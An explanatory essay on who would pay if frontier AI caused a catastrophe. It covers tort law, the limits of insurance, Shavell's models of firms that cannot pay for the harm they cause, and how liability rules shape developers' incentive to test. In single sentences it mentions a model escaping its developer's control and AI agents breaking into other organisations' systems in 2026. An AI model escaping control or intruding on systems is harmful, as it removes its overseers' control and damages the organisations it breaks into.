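# Who pays if frontier AI causes a catastrophe: liability, insurance and safety testing

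## What liability is, and why rare mass-casualty events strain it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies (the developers) train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and far more companies and people (the deployers) use them. If a model helps someone to kill many people or do billions of dollars of damage, the cost falls on the developer, its insurers, other firms in the supply chain, taxpayers or the victims. How that cost would be divided matters even if the disaster never happens, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has more reason to spend money on preventing it than one that expects others to pay.

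In the United States, the default liability rules come from tort law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of frontier developers "anemic" and expects the common law of torts, which judges have built up case by case, to govern the field until legislators change that.

### Torts, negligence and strict liability

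A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, and tort liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. Victims enforce this duty themselves, by suing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI governance, gives car accidents, punches, trespass and medical malpractice as examples in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. Victims can sue even if they never dealt with the defendant, which matters because most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have bought nothing from the developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. It falls on someone outside the sale, so the product's price does not reflect it.

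The general rule is negligence, under which a person or firm pays only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. An article in Lawfare points out that this duty extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, so frontier developers already have considerable exposure to liability. But the plaintiff (the party who sues) has to prove that the defendant was careless and that proper care would have prevented the injury. Courts also tend to judge carelessness narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of running someone over in his SUV. The court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects the same in AI cases, so a developer that ran all the standard tests before release would probably escape liability when a user later got around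 the safeguards, even if its own engineers had known that the safeguards were weak. Ramakrishnan is more positive about negligence, because it is flexible enough for courts to adapt to a technology with so many uses.

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that put others at high risk even when done carefully. The usual examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to add frontier AI development to the list. Suppose a developer could buy an extra safeguard for $10 million that no other company in the industry uses. Under negligence, the developer can probably skip it, since a court would be unlikely to call the industry's normal practice unreasonable. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider whether the safeguard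 would reduce its expected damages by more than $10 million.

Product liability falls between these two rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes it as strict liability of commercial sellers for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information. The victim does not have to prove carelessness but does have to prove a defect, which is hard to define for software that answers questions on every subject.

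A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover actual losses such as medical bills, lost wages and pain. In theory, they leave the victim no worse off than if the injury had never happened. Sometimes a jury adds punitive damages to punish or deter. Weil told Filan that under current US law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensatory award.

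### Insurance

Most firms buy liability insurance. They pay an insurer a regular fee, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay what they owe to victims, up to a maximum called the policy limit. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of owing $10 million. The insurer can expect about ten claims and $100 million in payments a year, so it needs $10,000 from each firm, plus something for its own costs and profit. This calculation works only because the insurer knows the odds from past claims and because one firm's accident does not make another's more likely. The insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover losses too large for it to bear alone.

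Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurers respond by leaving the first part of any loss with the customer, charging careless customers more and inspecting what they insure. Companies that sell cover for AI errors often run simulations to see how frequently a model fails, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and this amounts to an outside audit. Whether insurance makes a developer more or less careful depends largely on how well the insurer can measure the risk.

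### What a very large event does to this machinery

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a "stick" that deters harm by the threat of a penalty and also provides a remedy for victims. In a car accident, one payment does both. But a public fund that paid every victim in full would deter nobody, and a fine that went to the treasury would deter harm without compensating victims. Weil objects on this ground to the US law that caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is seen mainly as a way to compensate victims.

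A rare and enormous event weakens liability's ability both to compensate victims and to deter harm, most obviously because the money runs out. Weil put the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion. Filan compared that with the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of one statistical life, at which such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. (Weil added that tort judgments tend to value a death somewhat lower.) At $10 million each, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when the damages a court could award exceed its assets and insurance combined. Its victims are not fully compensated, and deterrence weakens too. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the company, one ten times bigger would cost it nothing more, so liability gives it no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

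For AI the insurance ceiling is much lower than $10 billion. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, the Hindustan Times reports. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told the paper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Nobody does, partly because insurers have no past claims from which to work out a premium. They also don't know which safety practices prevent disasters, so they cannot offer sensible discounts for them, and a careful developer may pay as much as a reckless one. Daniel Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would help insurers estimate the size of a loss, but to set a premium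 they also need its probability, which they cannot get from imagining a scenario in detail.

Many claims arriving at once are also a problem. The 10,000 firms in the example above had separate accidents, but firms that all rely on one model or piece of software can have the same accident on the same day. In November 2026 a fault in Microsoft's network servers, in which AI played no part, disrupted email for nearly 24 hours. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported problems in more than 70 countries, with hospitals, courts and the US House of Representatives among those affected, and cited an estimate of about $7 billion in losses. An insurer with policies on thousands of Microsoft's customers would have held something close to a single very large bet. Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurers have not taken on the same risk from other insurers.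 When so many people claim at once, victims wait years while courts decide how to divide a fixed sum.

If a catastrophe kills everyone, or disrupts society so badly that the legal system stops working, nobody can sue for the harm. Weil calls such harms, and those too large for any insurer or company to pay for, practically non-compensable. A duty to pay after the event cannot deter a developer from risking these harms, because the developer knows it will never have to pay for them. Weil and others therefore want to charge developers earlier, for smaller accidents that could have been far worse.

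### Who would pay, and in what order

If a disaster caused more damage than a developer could pay for, compensation would come from several sources in a rough order. No single rule sets that order, and lawyers would contest every step.

The developer's insurers pay first, up to the policy limits and only if the policies do not exclude that kind of event. Victims can then claim against the developer's own assets, probably in a bankruptcy court, where secured lenders are paid before them. Shareholders lose the value of their shares but ordinarily owe nothing more.

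Victims can also sue other defendants, such as a company that modified or deployed the model. According to Weil, most US states apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the responsible parties. That party can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Other states make each defendant pay only its own share. If the developer is bankrupt, a solvent deployer in a joint-and-several state may have to pay the developer's share as well as its own, while victims in other states lose that share.

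After the defendants comes the state. It usually has no legal duty to pay, but governments do fund relief after disasters, and sometimes they promise in advance to cover losses above what firms and insurers can bear. Such a promise is a government backstop, and according to the Hindustan Times some industry officials have already called for one. Victims carry whatever is left. (In practice they and their own health and property insurers often pay for the first months too, and try to recover the money later.)

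Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe causes $100 billion in damage. The developer's insurers pay $1 billion, its assets cover $40 billion and other defendants contribute $9 billion. Taxpayers and victims bear the remaining $50 billion. If the damage were $200 billion instead, the developer, its insurers and the other defendants would still pay the same amounts, and the loss left to taxpayers and victims would triple to $150 billion.

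### The events that legislators have in mind, and the record so far

Lawmakers and researchers mostly worry about three kinds of event: an attack with a biological or chemical weapon that a model helped to make, a cyberattack, and a model that escapes its developer's control. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier developers, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the $1 billion must be damage to or loss of property, and the harm must arise from a single incident. An earlier draft, which Assembly staff also analysed, set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people. The law excludes harm from publicly accessible information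 and from lawful activity of the federal government, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The definition determines which risks developers must report on, but not who pays for the harm.

Catastrophic harm means a single event that causes mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, though the exact threshold varies by statute. These thresholds are low compared with what a large developer can pay. Fifty-one deaths at $10 million each come to about half a billion dollars. An event could therefore cross the threshold and still end in an ordinary, if very expensive, lawsuit. The difficulties described above grow as the damage rises beyond the threshold.

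No reported AI event had reached these thresholds by late 2026. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), dated 5 November, states that no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths had occurred, judging by the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard study of how a first AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, told the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that there had been no major biological or chemical incident, though he expects that "something's eventually going to happen". Neither of two later events reached the thresholds. Microsoft's outage probably cost several billion dollars, but the company ruled out AI as a cause, and lost working time is not obviously damage to property in California's sense. On 19 November the European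 Commission confirmed an attack using AI tools, after which it took several applications offline; Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) reported no casualties and no loss near this scale.

The record has gaps. Baker Botts relied on what the laboratories chose to disclose, and the main public database of AI incidents depends on voluntary submissions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that this dependence is a source of bias. People would notice an event that killed thousands, but they might miss AI's part in it. They could also fail to recognise a slow theft of a billion dollars from many victims.

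All evidence on who would pay, and on how the prospect of paying affects a developer's precautions, is therefore indirect. Economists have modelled how firms behave when a possible loss exceeds their wealth, and legal scholars reason from existing doctrine to cases that no court has heard. There have been small AI lawsuits, and in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Other industries have had real disasters and real liability regimes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Researchers have also measured how accident rates changed when liability or insurance rules did. The terms on which insurers will and will not sell cover give some indication of how they see the risk, as do the laws that governments have passed or rejected. Experts have been surveyed too.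 For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists had little optimism about most of the measures and grew more doubtful about their feasibility. They answered in January and February 2025, well before the agent break-ins.

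## Economic models of precaution when harm exceeds what a firm can pay

The standard economic model of liability fits on one line. A firm does something that might cause an accident. It spends x dollars on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of the accident, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. An accident does H dollars of harm to other people. The total cost to society is the cost of the care plus the expected harm:

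x + p(x)H

Efficient care is the x that makes this sum as small as possible. It still leaves some risk, because past a certain point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. For a single precaution the test is simpler. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. (Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the economic theory of liability.)

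### A firm that can pay for any accident

If the firm can pay for any harm it causes, strict liability makes it pay H whenever harm occurs, so its expected cost is x + p(x)H, the same as society's. The firm minimizes this cost by choosing the efficient level of care, and no court has to work out what that level is.

Under negligence, the court does have to work out the efficient amount of spending on precaution, x*. If the court requires exactly that amount, a firm that spends x* owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is x*. A firm that spends less is liable, and its expected cost is at least x* + p(x*)H, because x* minimizes the sum of precaution spending and expected harm. The firm therefore spends exactly x*.

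*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses driving to show that the two rules lead to different amounts of risky activity. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for those accidents, so he ignores them when he decides how far to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for them, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the damages he expects to owe. Strict liability also reduces risky activity by businesses, because it raises their prices. Taxi firms that pay for every accident charge higher fares, so people take fewer rides.

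A developer's activity is training and releasing models. Suppose a release would earn $200 million but, even with efficient care, carry a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, which the developer could afford to pay. The expected harm is $500 million. Under negligence, a careful developer releases the model and keeps the $200 million. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $300 million, so it withholds the model or waits until it can reduce the risk. Courts applying negligence could partly correct for the excess activity by requiring more care than x*, which would make releases less profitable and so less common.

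Shavell's result applies to victims who are strangers to the firm, as most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be. Customers who understand a product's risks treat them as part of its price and buy less of it, so negligence works as well as strict liability for them. The result also assumes that victims cannot reduce the risk. Shavell proved that if they can, no liability rule gets both sides' care and activity right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. This matters for some cyberattacks, since a hospital can keep backups, but people can do much less to protect themselves from an engineered pandemic.

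In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that American courts are wrong to apply strict liability only to uncommon activities. People can do too much of a common activity, such as driving, as easily as a rare one.

### A firm that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added a limit on the firm's assets. Call them A. After an accident the firm pays H or A, whichever is smaller, so it now minimises

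x + p(x)·min(H, A)

If the firm's assets A are at least as large as the harm H, the limit on what it can pay doesn't change its choice of precaution. If A is smaller, the firm chooses precaution spending x to minimise x + p(x)A, where p(x) is the probability of the harm, and H no longer affects its choice.

A firm whose assets, A, are less than the harm it could cause, H, spends too little on care. At the efficient level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, so it lowers the probability of an accident by 1/H. The firm stops earlier, when its last dollar lowers the probability by 1/A. Because 1/A is bigger than 1/H, another dollar would still have prevented more than a dollar of expected harm. The size of the shortfall depends on how effectively spending reduces the probability of an accident. If doubling the safety budget always halves that probability, a firm's spending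 is proportional to the square root of what it could lose. A firm with a tenth of the assets needed to cover the harm would then spend about 32% of the efficient amount and run about three times the efficient risk. Shavell also found that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, equivalent to 200,000 deaths at $10 million each. A $5 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the precaution would be worth its cost to society. But the developer has only $200 billion in assets, so its own expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, and it won't spend $5 billion to save $1 billion. It would take the precaution only if at least $1 trillion of its own or an insurer's money were at risk, because 0.5% of $1 trillion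 is $5 billion.

The developer will also release models that it should not release. Even with the precaution, this release costs society $15 billion in care and expected harm. If the developer skips the precaution, it expects to lose only $2 billion, so it will release any model that earns more than that. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

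The $200 billion represents everything the developer's owners would lose if the company failed, which may be much more than the company has in the bank. The owners of a company with a market value of $1 trillion might have enough at stake to make the precaution worth paying for. But most of that value would be expected future profit, and a disaster that killed 200,000 people could destroy it even if no court awarded damages. In that case the owners would already have a strong reason to be careful, and liability would add little.

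In Shavell's 1986 model, negligence leads to somewhat more precaution than strict liability. If a court would certainly find the developer careless for skipping the precaution, buying it would remove all of the developer's liability rather than half. The developer would then buy it with $500 billion at stake, instead of the $1 trillion needed under strict liability, but still not with $200 billion. To keep the mathematics simple, Shavell assumed that spending on care does not reduce the money victims could claim. MacMinn dropped that assumption in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) and found that strict liability leads to more care than negligence. The correction is tiny for very unlikely accidents. In the example, the developer would have lost the $5 billion to victims anyway in 0.5% of cases, which makes the precaution only $25 million cheaper.

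Firms that could not pay for an accident also have little reason to insure against it. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly, the firm takes efficient care. Full cover for the $2 trillion harm would cost $20 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it, so the developer would spend $5 billion on the precaution. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, the premium stays the same and the policy covers all of the developer's losses, so the developer takes no care, which is worse than having no insurance. Even the $10 billion policies that Weil described to Filan would supply only 0.5%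 of the cover this developer would need.

Governments could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either an asset or an insurance requirement may keep out firms that should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cover its expected harm of $100,000 but not own the several million dollars its worst accident would cost.

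### Competition, bailouts and benefits to other people

The example assumes that the developer has no competitors. Suppose instead that it has some, and that the precaution takes three months, during which they win $4 billion of its profits. The precaution now costs the developer $9 billion, so it would take the precaution only if it had at least $1.8 trillion at stake. Most of the extra $4 billion is not a cost to society, because other firms earn it instead. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, worry about a "contagion effect", in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken the incentives of the rest. Holding all developers liable on the same terms would help, but only for harms that they could pay for.

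Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several other ways in which competition can distort care. Safety research costs a lot up front, and competitors can copy the results, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. A company that expects to fail unless it wins customers quickly has little to lose from an accident either. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund this research.)

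Liability also does not cover every harm that a race between AI developers causes. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by moving faster and taking less care. If OpenAI's next system then hurts someone, no court would plausibly hold Meta responsible.

The prospect of a government bailout weakens care further if the bailout would protect the developer's owners. Trout uses the economists' term "charity hazard" for the effect of a hoped-for rescue. If the state compensates victims only after the developer has lost everything, the developer's calculation does not change, because it still stands to lose A. But if the state would keep the company alive, its owners have less at stake. A 50% chance of a rescue that spared the owners any loss would cut the value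 of the precaution to them from $1 billion to $500 million.

Full liability can be too harsh when a model benefits people other than its developer, whereas every complication so far has led to too little care. Suppose a model would earn its developer $3 billion and give $30 billion of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, such as patients cured by a drug that scientists found with its help. Its expected harm is $10 billion. Releasing it would leave society $23 billion better off, but under strict liability a developer able to pay the full damages would expect to lose $7 billion, so it would cancel the release.

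This is one of the main reasons Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which he considers more sensitive to benefits that the developer does not capture. A developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing and could release the model. But it could also release a model with the same profits and expected harm that benefited no one else.

Weil agrees that AI may benefit people who don't pay for it. He would reward those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes rather than excuse developers from paying for harm, and he notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He also expects developers to find ways to reduce risk while keeping most of the benefits, in which case liability would mostly push them to adopt those measures. His subsidies would only work if the government could tell which models were going to be useful, which may be hard before release. But limited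 assets are a worse subsidy, because the share of expected harm that a developer avoids paying for grows with the danger of its model, regardless of how useful the model is. In the $2 trillion example, the developer imposes $20 billion of expected harm and expects to pay $2 billion, which leaves a gap of $18 billion.

### Liability or regulation

A regulator could simply order the developer to buy the $5 billion precaution. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and rules set in advance:

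- whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk;
- whether the firm could pay for the harm;
- whether victims would actually sue it;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when firms know more than regulators, because it lets firms choose their own precautions, but regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. A draft of the same article, Shavell (1983), concluded that liability is suited to ordinary torts, while activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

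Van der Merwe and his co-authors apply much the same reasoning to frontier AI. They see tort law as a stopgap until the United States has proper regulation, and as a useful supplement afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied that liability should be the main policy, with others filling its gaps.

Weil's best argument is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so a regulator cannot write rules that would do it. He thinks rules are good at making companies adopt established practices, but not at making them look for better ones. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look, and most of the expertise is inside the companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of this. They expect developers to know more than regulators, and think courts can adapt to new technology more easily than regulators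 can because courts judge each case on its facts. They add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in many states than one agency.

Regulation has a clear advantage over liability when a developer could not pay for the harm it causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues make this judgment-proof argument and add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms even when the defendant could pay more. Weil agrees that existing law fails in these cases. He wants to make developers pay early, for smaller accidents, and wants legislatures to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer or its own investors to put up the money could not deploy the system. Weil admits that the insurance requirement is partly regulation. He also admits that making developers pay for smaller accidents fails if those accidents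 are unlikely to precede a catastrophe, or if the measures that prevent them do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but the whole proposal depends on that judgment.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit is harder to assess. Weil expects harm from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace than harm from climate change, where nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular company's emissions. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. Investigators would try much harder after a mass-casualty attack, but they might still have to show which model the attackers used and whether they could have managed without it. If the developer in the $2 trillion example thought it had only an even chance of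 losing in court, it would need $2 trillion at stake, twice the earlier amount, before it bought the precaution.

Liability can cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone sues, whereas inspectors have to check careful and careless firms alike. That is a strong argument against inspecting every car trip, but a weaker one against inspecting frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them. Administrative costs therefore don't decide between the two approaches. Weil argues that strict liability is cheaper to apply than negligence because courts can skip the technical question of what reasonable care required. But the damages he proposes would raise a harder question, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. He answers that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, before they have seen the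 system fail.

Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most cases settle without setting a precedent. Weil proposes that legislatures set the liability rules in advance, because developers respond to what they expect to pay rather than to the eventual award. This answers the objection only if legislatures act, and the regulation that van der Merwe and colleagues prefer also depends on legislatures acting.

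The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Weil accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary, for example to protect models from hackers working for foreign governments. Van der Merwe and colleagues want legislatures to be careful about letting compliance with safety rules protect a developer from lawsuits, and Weil wants any new safety law to state that it does not displace tort claims. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither regulation nor liability is always better, and that using them together is generally best. In his model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while liability is too weak when firms might escape suit or be unable to pay. With regulation alone, developers would also do too much of a risky activity, because a company that followed the rules would not pay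 for the remaining harm.

Under a combination, someone still has to discover the precautions. A regulator that knew about the $5 billion safeguard could require it, and the developer's limited assets would no longer matter. But the developer is more likely to know about it, and has little reason to tell the regulator if it expects to be ordered to spend the $5 billion. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, went further in 2026, arguing that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, which makes liability alone "in certain respects perverse" for governing AI. He therefore wants government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate those risks properly.

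## The argument that a developer able to test should pay for failures

Shavell preferred liability partly because firms often know more about their risks than the government does. Some writers on AI go further and argue that this knowledge is a reason to make the developer pay. A developer can search its model for dangers more cheaply than anyone else, because it has the model, the training records and the engineers. It alone decides whether to release the model. The people it might harm cannot examine the model, and most can do little to protect themselves. If the developer is liable, the company that decides how much to test also pays for the harm if it tests too little.

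The argument goes back to Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who wrote in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law could do this by putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this idea into a test for courts. Under the usual negligence test, named after the judge Learned Hand, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, and the injurer pays if the precaution would have cost less. Hirschoff and Calabresi proposed that courts decide only which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it, and that this party bear the loss. A developer could therefore owe damages for a flaw that no reasonable test would have caught.

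Weil makes this kind of argument about AI. He says developers should pay for harm whether or not they followed best practice, because they know their systems better than regulators do. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) also argues from what developers are able to find out. People cannot predict AI behaviour by intuition, as they often can with other people, so somebody has to investigate it, and the companies best able to do so currently have the least incentive. But Rane would make responsibility depend on what each party knew or could have found out, which is closer to negligence. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat developers as manufacturers under state product liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that creators should be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s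 Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

### How the liability rule changes the incentive to test

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that will cause $50 billion of harm. A $100 million test would certainly find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $1 billion. The developer can afford to pay for the test, the fix and the harm.

Under strict liability, a developer that does not test expects to pay $500 million in damages. If it tests, it has a 1% chance of needing the $1 billion fix, which is an expected cost of $10 million. Testing therefore saves $490 million in expectation before the cost of the test, and $390 million after it. Society saves the same amount. (Without the test, the fix would not be worth buying, because it would cost $1 billion to prevent $500 million of expected harm.)

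Now suppose the developer owes damages only for dangers it knew about. If it does not test, it knows of none and owes nothing. If it tests, it pays $100 million for the test and expects to pay $10 million for the fix, so not testing is $110 million cheaper.

Negligence law covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered, as well as those the developer knew about. But for an undiscovered danger, a plaintiff has to prove what a test would have found, and the best evidence of carelessness is often a company's own record of what it knew. A developer that runs fewer tests has fewer such records. This problem led Ramakrishnan to doubt that liability would get developers to investigate their models.

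Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, explain that the results for negligence depend on whether courts judge only a firm's precautions or also its decision whether to investigate. A court that knew the figures in the example would call it careless to skip the test, so the developer would run it to avoid liability.

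A negligence rule can even lead to too much testing, as Shavell argued with the economist Louis Kaplow. Suppose the $1 billion fix prevented only $40 billion of the harm. The test would save society $390 million before its cost. If courts held developers liable only if they had not made the fix, the test would save the developer $490 million, because victims would bear the remaining $10 billion of harm. The developer would be willing to pay $450 million for a test worth only $390 million to society.

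Shavell's result for strict liability assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. If the developer in the example had only $5 billion to lose, testing would save it $40 million, so it would skip the $100 million test. The test would be worth its price only if the developer had at least $11 billion to lose.

Insurance can also discourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle modelled a firm that can find out, for free, whether its accidents would be small or large. Knowing helps the firm choose the right amount of care, but it might get bad news and face higher costs. A firm that stays ignorant can insure at a price based on the average risk. If it dislikes uncertainty enough, it prefers not to know. This probably describes a doctor or a small business better than a frontier developer, whose shareholders can spread their money across many companies.

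The incentive to test also depends on whether the developer must publish the results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much their products will harm customers. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers become suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but they cannot tell whether such a firm hid a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, customers learn whatever firms discover, but firms test less.

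Suppose a test has an even chance of a good result, which would raise a firm's profits by $60 million, or a bad one, which would cut them by $50 million if published. Before subtracting the cost of the test, a firm that must publish expects to gain $5 million from it. A firm that can hide bad results expects to gain about $30 million, assuming its silence doesn't make customers suspicious. If the test costs $10 million, only the second firm will run it. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on whether the good results from extra testing outweigh the harm from hiding bad ones.

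They reached the same conclusion for negligence, because in their model firms take the required care and then owe nothing. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers who expect full compensation are not deterred by a bad result. If customers can also reduce the risk themselves, a strictly liable firm even has a reason to publish bad results, since its customers will then use the product more safely.

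Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, so their fears would not directly reduce its sales. Bad test results would hurt the developer mainly through regulators, lawsuits and public anger. Under negligence, a developer could have more reason to avoid testing than in the model, because plaintiffs could also use a bad result as evidence.

### What a testing requirement would add

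A government can stop developers from benefiting from ignorance by ordering them to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if regulators could perfectly control how much firms investigate, they should make firms publish what they find, because firms could no longer respond by investigating less.

A testing requirement also works on some developers that could not pay for the harm. The developer with $5 billion at stake would not run the $100 million test voluntarily. But if the law required the test and it found the flaw, the developer would face a near-certain loss of $5 billion instead of a 1% chance of that loss, so it would pay $1 billion for the fix.

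Required tests cover only what the regulator thought to include. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from US product rules. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not how toxic its smoke is. A regulator of frontier AI would likewise miss dangers that its experts had not yet imagined, so a required test is better treated as a minimum than as a complete account of reasonable care.

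Required tests would also give courts a dated record of what the developer knew at release. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the adequacy of testing before deployment would be one factor in deciding whether a model was defective. Rane proposes that courts presume AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that independent testers had tried the system on a representative sample of its actual uses, and by providing data and code that others could check. This rule would reward better evidence as well as more testing. It suits Rane's own examples, a self-driving car and a hiring tool, better than it suits a biological attack, which would be very unlikely to appear in such a sample.

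### Compliance as a defence

Some people want to go further and protect developers from lawsuits if they pass the required tests. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, argues that without this protection, courts decide what care was necessary only after someone has been harmed, and that judges and jurors are not experts. A juror might have to consider whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. If passing the tests were a defence, developers would know in advance what they have to do.

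A defence also gives developers a reason to test. In the example, a developer expects to spend $110 million on testing and any necessary fix, and it will do so if this protects it from $500 million of expected damages. Under one proposed design, developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. They would meet a higher standard of care than the law now requires, and in return victims could not sue them over users' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete to offer this oversight, which might produce better testing methods but might also let developers choose the most lenient examiner.

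A complete defence gives the developer no financial reason to do more than the test requires. Suppose the required test finds the flaw only half the time, leaving a 0.5% chance of $50 billion in harm, or $250 million in expectation. A second test that would certainly find the remaining flaws costs $50 million and would save society $245 million before subtracting the cost of the test. A strictly liable developer would buy the second test, but a developer protected by the defence would not, so victims or taxpayers would bear the risk.

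Weil made a similar objection to a proposal from Anthropic in 2024. In a letter to California lawmakers, the company had said that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards and that shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil pointed out that the same letter described AI safety as a nascent field in which best practices were still a subject of original research. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helped someone attack a city's power grid.

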